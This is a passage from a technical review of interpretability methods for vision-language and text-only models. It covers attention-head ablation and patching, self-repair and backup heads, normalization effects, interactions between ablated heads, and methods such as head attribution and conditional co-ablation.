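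A joint patch may have a larger effect. *Pixels Versus Priors* took the average difference between the model's states for a question about "most" strawberries and one about "this" strawberry, then added it to the last token's state over four to eight layers. On images where the model had given the wrong answer, this changed 46% to 57% of colour answers from the colour in the picture to the usual one, and 90% to 94% in the opposite direction. Intervening at the last token can therefore produce the knowledge-based answer in about half of these cases, but the added vector reflects the effects of every component up to that point, so the result doesn't show that the promoting heads could do the same.

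### Could unequal margins produce the asymmetry?

Zeroing the promoting heads flips most knowledge-based answers and almost no image-based ones. Lietzow and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads inject stored knowledge and that the visual answer does not require a similar contribution. But whether an answer flips also depends on its margin over the competing answer before the ablation.

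Two imaginary models show the problem. Each model's score is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", and it is the sum of the contributions from the promoting heads and the rest of the model. In the first model, the heads are an override that supports "red" on the "usually" question and does nothing on the "here" question. In the second, they are a switch that supports "red" on one question and "blue" equally strongly on the other. Each pair of figures gives the value for "usually" first and "here" second.

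| Model | Heads add | Rest of the model adds | Intact score | Score with heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | +5 / 0 | −3 / −6 | +2 / −6 | −3 / −6 |
| Switch | +3 / −3 | −1 / −3 | +2 / −6 | −1 / −3 |

Both models change from "red" to "blue" on the "usually" question and keep "blue" on the "here" question, so the flip rate cannot distinguish them. The logit difference on the "here" question does, because it stays at −6 in the override model but moves halfway to zero in the switch model.

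The same margins could explain the patching results. As with the three strawberry heads, a patch can flip the answer when the reverse patch doesn't, because a shift of 2.5 changes the sign of a score of +2 but not of −6.

Lietzow and colleagues do not report the margins on the two questions before any intervention, but indirect signs suggest they were unequal. Every model except Qwen 7B got most of the "usually" questions about recoloured objects wrong, so many of the correct answers probably had small margins. The models got nearly all of the "here" questions right. Within both the Qwen and PaliGemma families, the larger model answered more "usually" questions correctly and lost a smaller share of those correct answers under ablation, as we would expect if its margins were larger. LLaVA-NeXT does not fit this pattern when compared with the other families, and the number of ablated heads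 also differed between models.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the same 16 internal features from a text-only Gemma model while it classified statements from several categories as true or false. In two categories no answer flipped, which the paper attributes to the right answer's large initial margin over the wrong one.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the final lead of the picture's colour on images from the same dataset. It ranged from about 0.6 to 5.7 logits across models, and was at most 1.0 in LLaVA-NeXT, which both studies used. LLaVA-NeXT also lost the most image-based answers when its promoting heads were zeroed, which fits the margin explanation. But it lost only 7.5% of them, very few for such a narrow lead. This suggests that the heads do contribute less to "blue" on the "here" question than to "red" on the "usually" question. The comparison is rough, because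 the 1.0 figure also covers images on which the usual colour won.

Lietzow and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the heads act more like a switch. On the "here" question, the selected heads in the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT gave image tokens a larger share of their attention, by 19 to 24 percentage points on average. In PaliGemma the share hardly changed. Lietzow and colleagues also subtracted each head's output on the "usually" question from its output on the "here" question, and converted the difference to scores for every token. For a few late heads in each model, which they call writing heads, the altered colour was among the top 20 tokens in more than 80% of examples. Most earlier heads showed no such effect. They call these routing heads, because they affect the answer without directly raising the score of either colour. The writing heads therefore support "blue" on the "here"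 question, oppose it on the "usually" question, or do both, none of which is the same as adding "red".

### The zero baseline and the missing control

Zero ablation also removes the heads' average output, so if the promoting heads favour "red" somewhat on both questions, zeroing them pushes both answers towards "blue". The answer to the "here" question is already "blue", so this push cannot flip it to "red", however fragile it is. The direction of the push would then explain the low flip rate for image-based answers.

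Lietzow and colleagues ablated the heads only by replacing their outputs with zeros. Repeating the ablation with mean outputs, as Li and Subramani did for their text-only circuits, would show how much the results depend on this choice.

They also did not run a matched control that zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Knowledge-based answers with narrow margins might flip under almost any disturbance. The suppressing heads provide a partial control, since they lie at similar depths and zeroing them flipped at most 19.2% of these answers. But there are fewer of them, and removing them may strengthen the usual colour, which would mask generic damage.

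In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did run a random control in a closely related experiment. They showed LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 absurd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with a sentence to complete ("The wolf is howling at the"). They identified 20 heads that favoured the common-sense word and 20 that favoured what the picture showed. Increasing the first group's attention to the text and reducing the second group's attention to the image raised the share of common-sense answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74%. The same changes to 100 random heads made no substantial difference. This is some evidence that the effect depends on which heads are changed, although rescaling attention is gentler than zeroing a head's whole output.

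### Heads found by changing the picture

Comparing two questions about one picture might miss the heads that read the colour from the image, so Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the question held fixed, patching between runs on the original and recoloured pictures. This selected 1.6% to 5.8% of each model's heads, and the first procedure had also selected 61% of them. Zeroing the new promoting heads gave very different results.

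| Model | Knowledge-based answers flipped | Image-based answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the asymmetry reverses. The heads found by changing the question matter mainly for knowledge-based answers, and the heads found by changing the picture matter mainly for image-based ones. Neither margins nor generic damage alone can easily explain this, because the more fragile kind of answer should then have been affected more by ablating either set of heads. This is some of the study's best evidence that the selected heads have specific roles.

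The ablation result also complicates the idea of a visual default, because two fifths of Qwen 3B's image-based answers depended on a small set of heads, much as its knowledge-based answers did.

Lietzow and colleagues nevertheless count the result in favour of their conclusion, because the image-based answers still flipped less often than the knowledge-based answers in the main experiment, where 68% to 96% flipped. This comparison is fairer than the original because it tests each kind of answer by removing heads selected for it, and the result holds in all five models. It supports the claim that image-based answers are harder to flip, but this could be because the model needs no special heads for them, because they start with a wider lead, or because many more heads carry the picture's colour than patching at the last token can find. Only the first explanation would make vision a default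 in the sense Lietzow and colleagues intend.

In the PaliGemma models, the new heads mattered more for knowledge-based answers than for image-based ones, so changing the picture apparently did not isolate the heads that read its colour.

### Other pictures and smaller samples

To test beyond colour, Lietzow and colleagues used 42 of the absurd scenes from Ortu and colleagues, each recast as a pair of questions, one ending in "here?" and the other in "generally?". They had no answer key, so they used each model's top answers to the two questions as the competing tokens and kept the images where these differed. After they checked by hand that the answers made sense, 17 to 33 images per model remained.

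Patching on these images selected 66 of the 74 promoting heads found with the recoloured objects, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. We would expect a random draw to include about two of the 74. Using so few images should make the selection noisier, so the agreement is more impressive. The heads evidently respond to the difference between questions about the picture and questions about things in general, whether or not the questions concern colour.

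The lag between the two patching directions replicated less well. In four models, patches from "here" still reached a 50% flip rate 1 to 8 layers earlier than patches in the other direction. In LLaVA-NeXT, where the lag had been 19 layers, both directions now reached 50% at layer 16.

Lietzow and colleagues also checked whether the selection depended on particular images. They split each model's examples into five parts and repeated the selection with each part left out in turn. In 19 of the 25 runs they got exactly the same promoting heads. The other runs differed by one to three heads, all close to the cut-off. The selection was least stable for LLaVA-NeXT, with an exact match in only one of five runs.

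This check covers the selection of heads but not the ablation. Lietzow and colleagues used the same images to choose the heads and to measure the effect of removing them, which can exaggerate the effect. Choosing the heads on four parts and ablating them on the fifth would avoid the problem. Since the selection barely changed from run to run, the flip rates would probably not change much either.

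## Why a working component can be removed without visible effect

If ablating a component leaves the answer unchanged, the component may have played no part in producing it, but there are other possible explanations. Other components may share its work, or they may contribute more or stop counteracting it once it is gone. A normalization layer may scale up whatever remains. In a model that takes both images and text, the same answer may also be available from another source.

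When several components contribute to an answer, removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if no other component compensates, as with the 21 promoting heads that Lietzow and colleagues found in Qwen 7B. If either of two components is enough by itself, like the two causes in the barn example, removing one may not even change the logit difference.

Researchers speak of self-repair when an ablation changes what other parts of the network do, and the change offsets some of the loss.

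### Measuring self-repair

A head's direct effect is what its own term in the residual vector adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything else held fixed. Ablating the head removes this amount. If nothing later in the network responds, the logit falls by the same amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

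$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the strawberry head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of "red", and ablation reduces this to zero, so that $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If the logit of "red" falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means the rest of the network has made up 60% of the lost direct effect.

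The formula works best for late heads that contribute directly to the answer's logit. An early head may add almost nothing directly to the logit but supply information that later heads use. Removing it can then lower the logit by far more than its direct effect, which makes the measured self-repair negative. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. The formula also gives only a net figure, so repair by some components can hide damage to others.

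### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case comes from GPT-2 small, a text-only model, on the "Mary and John" task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with means, they were surprised that the logit difference dropped by only 5% from its usual 3.56. Other heads now affected the output directly, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like the main heads, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

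Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the task, removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so separate ablations accounted for only about half of the heads' combined effect.

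The rise in the backups' contribution doesn't by itself prove that they protected the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 ± 0.09. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice as much, so other parts of the network probably offset some of the loss when the backups couldn't respond.

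Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards the model for working without them. Evidence that backups can form without dropout came a year later.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained without dropout. They resample-ablated whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 support the answer more strongly, while the other attention layers barely changed.

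Later components restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Changes in attention mattered more after ablations in early layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda extended this work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to a million tokens of ordinary text. They found self-repair in many late heads across several families of text-only models. The repair was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than replaced the head's lost contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

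It is still unclear why training produces networks like this. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training occasionally breaks components by accident, so a network that can cope with losses does better. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it only if no earlier head has. They supported this by giving the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual vector that the main heads normally receive, after which the backups began copying the name. But they note that some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't cover every head.

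### Normalization

Some self-repair requires no other head or MLP to change. Before the final conversion to logits, most language models divide the residual vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its size. Components that support the same answer tend to add vectors pointing in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the total shorter. The divisor drops to $S'$, and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

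$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is measured relative to the average over all tokens. Suppose "red" has a logit of 15, the strawberry head directly adds 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The scaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$, and the loss of the head takes away $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21, almost the same as in the earlier example, although no other component did anything different.

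Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of the text-only model Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP in the same layer work in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the head. Replacing the head's output with zeros still sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had supported that token. For another head in the same model, they examined the final normalization's divisor on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They roughly estimate that, across models, normalization compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

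Final normalization matters much less for the measures used in most vision-language studies. Apart from any fixed bias, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so a scaling of 1.02 adds only 0.04 to a logit difference of 2. This scaling can't by itself change which answer ranks first. Normalization inside the network can have a larger effect because it changes the input to later components.

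Later work on text-only models fits this reasoning. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalization divisors at their original values, the backup components in GPT-2 kept about 80% of the growth in their measured importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured the difference between the logits for "true" and "false" and attributed at most 4.5% of the response it checked to rescaling.

### Opposition that falls away

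Ablating a component can also stop another component from counteracting it. Suppose the strawberry head adds 1 to the logit of "red", and a later MLP neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. When the head is ablated, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

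Rushing and Nanda found neurons in text-only models that help offset the loss of an ablated attention head. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that did most to offset the loss had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied with the text. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

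Ablating a head also usually changes the MLP output in the head's own layer, even if the network contains no backup. This is the change that the additive model ignores, and Khemais shows that it equals

$$\Delta = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R, \qquad \|R\| \le \Lambda\|\eta\|^2$$

As before, $\eta$ is the head's term, $r$ is the residual vector that includes it, and $g$ is the normalization and the MLP together. The matrix $Dg(r)$ describes how the output of $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The remainder $R$ comes from the curvature of $g$, which $\Lambda$ bounds. Ablating the head reduces support for "red" by more than the head's direct effect if the MLP had been turning $\eta$ into further support for "red", and by less if the MLP had been counteracting $\eta$, which looks like self-repair.

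### Do backups switch on, or respond all along?

The word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until another one fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such components respond all along, at a fixed rate. Its authors studied four text-only models that judged statements true or false. Instead of deleting the neurons that carried most of the verdict, they weakened the signal in steps. They write the signal's strength as $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Over this range, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

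$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit's contribution grows as the main signal weakens, and the paper calls the unit a counterweight. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at three signal strengths and used it to predict the unit's contribution at two others. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the contribution varied. A unit that switched on only after a large loss of signal would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

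Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads tested on the "Mary and John" task also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. They did not necessarily oppose the right answer in the intact model. The same formula can describe a backup whose support grows and an opponent whose opposition shrinks, because the two differ mainly in their starting value. The eight backups measured by Gong and colleagues, for example, already had a positive combined contribution of 0.57 before the ablation.

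The evidence for a fixed response is good, but it covers only one true-or-false task and one name-completion task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit. For the true-or-false task, the researchers chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures each mechanism's contribution separately. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, another text-only model, total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 was a backup response, and the rest came from weaker suppression and normalization. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression. But the study counts as backup the net change in every component outside the ablated heads and a chosen set of suppressing heads, so some of that response may be reduced suppression by other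 components.

### Another route to the same answer

In a vision-language model, information from the picture can reach the answer by more than one route. The last position, where the model produces its answer, can attend to the image positions directly or to the question's positions, which may already have taken information from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses by patching all the question's positions with states from a run on a different picture. When the model had to name an object, its answer still followed the original picture in 100% of synthetic cases and 97% of natural ones. When it had to judge where one object was relative to another, its answer followed the patched states in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of natural ones.

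The model therefore normally names objects by the direct route. When the researchers blocked that route, it could still name them through the text positions. It was not guessing, because when the images were removed, its accuracy was only 24.5% for synthetic pictures and 9.6% for natural ones.

Blocking attention from the last position cannot change what earlier positions hold, because information flows only forwards through the sequence. The question's positions must therefore have already held the object's identity in the intact run, and the block changed how much the last position used them. An experimenter who used only knockout could conclude that the direct route was unimportant, even though it was the route the intact model relied on.

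An ablation can also leave an answer unchanged because the model can produce it without the information that was removed. Suppose an experimenter ablates the heads that carry colour from the image and asks the model the colour of an ordinary red strawberry. The model may still answer "red" from a stored association between strawberries and that colour. If the strawberry in the image were blue, the same ablation could change the answer.

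*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports this kind of fallback in a vision-language model. After 50 heads that contributed most to processing the image were removed, the model's captions relied heavily on generic language patterns. The damage from these ablations was visible, and question-answering accuracy had already dropped to 68% with 20 heads removed. Such a fallback could hide the loss on questions where the usual answer is also the right one.

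### How much self-repair has been measured in multimodal models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the direct effect of individual heads in a text-generating vision-language model with the change in output after ablating them. The GPT-2 figures may not apply to these models, since the figures describe heads that copy names in sentences, and GPT-2 takes no image input.

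The closest measurement comes from CLIP's image encoder. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) replaced the activations of all the neurons in one MLP layer with their means and let the rest of the network respond. The model then classified 52.3% of images correctly. A second test removed only the neurons' contributions to the output through later attention heads and didn't let other components adjust. Accuracy was 29.6%. The second test removed fewer of the neurons' effects but reduced accuracy more, and the researchers attribute the 22.7-percentage-point gap to self-repair.

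That is a large gap, but it concerns a whole layer of neurons rather than a single head. The second test also mixes altered contributions with others the network computed from unaltered ones, and this inconsistency may cause some of the extra damage.

Other multimodal studies show that performance survives a removal, but not which components respond. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention in the last 6 to 24 layers of the vision encoder that supplies LLaVA 13B. The language model could still recover which part of an object each image region showed, but it did so in later layers as the study blocked more of the encoder's attention. This is evidence that one module can make up for another. However, the study measured what researchers can identify from the image vectors, so it does not show whether a particular head replaced a lost one.

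*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained vision-language models to compare two images better, then reset the attention of the heads involved. In one version of the training, the reset removed 75% of the improvement in one model and 37% in another. Resetting random sets of heads removed at most 14% and 0.4%, respectively. The paper concludes that other routes compensate when the heads are reset. The partial losses could also mean that those routes were already contributing in parallel before the reset.

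*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image-only model with random disturbances of the same size. It found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on how much the ablation disturbed the network. Similar controls would help distinguish self-repair from a general tolerance of disturbance in vision-language models.

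### Is a compensated component unnecessary?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important if the network fully makes up for its loss. One answer is that the head is unnecessary, because the behaviour survives without it. This is the right answer for someone who wants to shrink a model, or to stop a behaviour by deleting a head. Deleting the strawberry head, for example, will not stop the model from answering "red" if the rest of the network makes up for the loss.

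The other answer is that ablation tests a different network from the one the experimenter wanted to explain. In the intact GPT-2 model, the three main heads copy the name. Other heads can copy it after an ablation, but that doesn't change what happened before. When one cause preempts a backup, most philosophers would likewise say that the effect was caused by whatever acted, not by the backup. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem of responsibility and suggest that theories of what caused a particular event may help.

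The two answers are compatible, because one concerns what the model needs and the other what it uses. But the second answer is more persuasive when a backup takes over than when a later component stops opposing the ablated one. If a head adds 1 and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net contribution in the intact model is 0.3, and ablation measures it correctly. With a backup, the head may have supplied the whole effect, so ablation understates what it did. Holding the later components at their original outputs does not distinguish the two cases, since ablation would then remove the full direct effect in both. To tell them apart, experimenters also have to check whether the later component was already opposing the model's answer in the intact model.

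Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for deciding which heads belong in a circuit than for estimating how much each one contributes. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head will often still stand out even when repair hides part of its effect. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly left out, as are heads on narrow tasks where the network fully compensates for their removal.

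## Removing components in groups

An experimenter has to remove heads together to find those that can substitute for each other, which requires knowing which ones to remove. Lietzow and colleagues found 21 promoting heads in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 784 heads. These heads form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and each combination would need its own run on every test image. Lietzow and colleagues avoided this search by removing the heads they had identified by patching, but patching can miss heads that matter only when others are removed.

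### How the effects of separate ablations combine

Let $e(S)$ be the fall in the logit difference when the experimenter ablates the set of heads $S$. The interaction between heads A and B is the part of their joint effect that the two separate effects don't account for:

$$I_{AB} = e(\{A,B\}) - e(\{A\}) - e(\{B\})$$

If the effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. It is positive if each head can cover for the other, because the damage appears only when both are gone. It is negative if the two heads work in sequence and the answer needs both, because once one is gone there is little left for the other to lose. (The interaction in the earlier discussion of patching is a different quantity, which relates one head to everything that bypasses it.)

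The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of a positive interaction. Gong and colleagues found a drop of 0.28 logits from removing the three main heads, 0.30 from removing the eight backups, and 1.30 from removing all eleven, so the interaction between the two sets is 0.72.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in text-only models. It studies induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to what followed the current token the last time it appeared. It compares the effects of removing the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the larger "community" of heads they belong to, and the whole community. Removing the five alone eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's improvement on repeated text. In the four models where the five mattered on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing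 the rest was well over the effect of removing the whole community. Heads that work in sequence would produce this result, but so would a ceiling effect, since a model can't lose much more than its entire improvement.

A larger set has an interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for noising, and Gong and colleagues for ablation, that the total effect is

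$$e(S) = \sum_{i \in S} e(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I_T$$

where $I_T$ is the part of the effect of removing $T$ that no smaller subset accounts for. The 21 promoting heads in Qwen 7B have 2,097,130 such terms, so nobody can measure them all separately.

Because the terms can be positive or negative, a larger group does not always have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on a contrasting sentence, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads in the known "Mary and John" circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

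Even when components don't interact, removing them as a group can hide their individual effects if those effects oppose each other. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identified two groups of heads in five vision-language models, "driving" heads that promote hallucination and "resisting" heads that work against it. On 500 examples not used to choose the heads, removing driving heads reduced hallucination and removing resisting heads increased it. Removing equal numbers of both gave a rate in between, often close to that of the intact model or above it. Testing only the mixed group could have led an experimenter to conclude that these heads had little to do with hallucination.

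### Head attribution

Researchers can avoid choosing a group in advance by ablating many random groups of heads and working out each head's contribution from the results. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) introduced this method for neural networks in general. Kim and colleagues adapted it to the attention heads of vision-language models and called it head attribution.

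Kim and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and kept 200 photographs for which the model answered correctly. To cut a head off from the photograph, they replaced its image keys and values with averages over 100 other photographs. They measured the logit of the correct answer relative to the average logit over the vocabulary, and rescaled it so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head cut off scores 0.

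The heads were first ablated one at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the distance between these two extremes. Either many heads each contribute a little, or other heads compensate for the ablated one. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For head attribution, Kim and colleagues ablated a random 75% of the heads, recorded the score, and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They then fitted a linear model to 80% of the runs:

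$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score, and the weight $\theta_n$ is the estimated contribution of head $n$. On the remaining runs, the linear model explained between 77% and 92% of the variance on average, depending on the vision-language model. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.88 for all ten vision-language models.

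Suppose heads A and B can each supply the whole answer, so the score is 1 if either is intact and 0 if neither is. Ablating A alone in the intact model has no effect. But when 75% of heads are ablated at random, B is missing in three quarters of the runs, and in those runs the score depends on A, so A's fitted weight is 0.75. If the answer instead needs both heads, ablating A alone destroys it, yet A's weight is only 0.25, because A makes a difference only in the quarter of runs where B is intact. Head attribution with heavy ablation is therefore good at finding heads that can replace each other but poor at finding heads that depend on each other.

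In the same example, a linear model can fit well even when the heads interact. It explains 86% of the variance when either head is enough, which makes the two perfect substitutes, and 40% when the answer needs both. The fits that Kim and colleagues report are therefore compatible with a great deal of redundancy, and the weights don't show which heads can replace which.

Kim and colleagues checked the weights with two tests. For faithfulness, they started with every head cut off from the image and restored heads in order of weight until the score passed 0.8. For completeness, they started with the intact model and removed heads in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. In all ten models, both tests took fewer heads with this order than when heads were ordered by attention to the image, by the effect of single-head ablation, or at random. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weights also did better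 when each run ablated more than half of the heads, which fits the example of two heads that can replace each other.

Completeness took many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was wider in larger models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant heads, and that larger models have more of them. They could have made a stronger argument. If the heads' effects added up, the two counts would be the same, since heads that supply 0.8 of the score by themselves would leave 0.2 when removed. The gap is therefore direct evidence of interactions that the linear model leaves out. Ordinary saturation would also produce this gap, so it doesn't show that inactive heads become active when others are removed. Once a few heads have supplied the word "dog", more copies of the same information may hardly raise its logit.

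The method is slow, taking about 0.8 hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a single graphics processor, or about 160 hours for 200 photographs. The weights changed little when the question was reworded, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 to the original weights across nine rewordings. They vary more between pictures, because some heads matter for nearly every picture and others only for certain kinds of object. A group chosen from photographs of dogs may therefore be incomplete for photographs of boats.

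In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) build groups from patching scores, which takes far fewer runs. They ran three vision-language models on pairs of pictures in which two objects had swapped places, and patched each head from one picture's run into the other's. They ranked the heads by restoration score, then mean-ablated either the top $k$ heads or all the others, for increasing $k$. They conclude that about 1% of the heads in the language model drive answers such as "left" and "right". The highest score for a single head was 1.0 in a Gemma model with 272 language-model heads, 0.32 in a Ministral model with 832, and 0.26 in an InternVL model with 1,152. This fits the finding that larger models distribute a task over more heads, although three models from different families are weak evidence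 for a trend. Because they patch by denoising, they can miss heads that have an effect only in combination.

### Conditional co-ablation

Experimenters often know some of the important heads and want to find the ones that take over when those are removed. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation for this purpose. They ablate each remaining head in the intact model and again after removing the known group, then rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows.

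Suppose the known group contains only the strawberry head, A, and there are two candidates, B and C. The logit difference between "red" and "blue" starts at 2.

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| A | 1.8 |
| B | 1.9 |
| C | 1.9 |
| A and B | 0.0 |
| A and C | 1.7 |

Ablating B reduces performance by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1.8 after A is ablated. This increase of 1.7 equals the interaction between A and B, $2 - 0.2 - 0.1$. Ablating C also reduces performance by 0.1 in the intact model, but its effect stays the same after A is ablated.

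Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head that is completely idle in the intact model can match an irrelevant head in activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on those can tell the two apart. They also prove that when a group is removed, the change in a remaining head's ablation effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to the group. Two measurements per head are therefore enough to find the total without computing each term.

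Their score uses the whole output instead of a single logit difference. Let $\delta z_u$ be the change in all the logits when head $u$ is ablated in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ the further change when $u$ is ablated after the known group $S$. The score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. If "red" and "blue" were the only two words, $\mathcal{E}$ would be $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the logit difference, where $p$ is the probability of "red". With a starting difference of 2, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.105. Head B would then score $0.105 \times (1.8^2 - 0.1^2)$, or 0.34, and head C would score 0. Because the measure squares the changes, it cannot distinguish a head that begins to support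 the answer from one that begins to oppose it.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. Given the three main name-copying heads as the known group, it had to find the eight documented backups among 141 candidates. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects called AtP*, reached 0.665, and ordinary single-head ablation reached 0.603. Only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups, so 0.941 may overstate the accuracy at the top of the ranking.

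The comparison with AtP* is somewhat unfair, because only conditional co-ablation used prior knowledge of which heads to remove first. Some other measurements on the intact model did about as well as conditional co-ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the main heads reached 0.93, but this also requires knowing the main heads. Ranking them by their attention to the right name reached 0.96, but this requires knowing what the backups do.

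The improvement over AtP* depends much more on comparing each head's effect before and after the removal than on the particular measure of change. Measuring the effect only after the removal gave 0.758, while taking the difference between AtP* scores before and after it gave 0.938.

The method might also have picked out heads that respond to any damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real group in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they shifted the output. When the method started from these wrong groups, its score for finding the backups fell to 0.40 ± 0.13. Leaving heads out of the right group affected the score less than adding unrelated ones. The score was 0.94 with only one of the three main heads and 0.74 with four unrelated heads added to the right group.

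The test is somewhat circular, because the first list of backup heads also came from removing the main heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and are built to copy names but contribute little. On these five heads, three of which were on the first list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single-head ablation scored 0.444.

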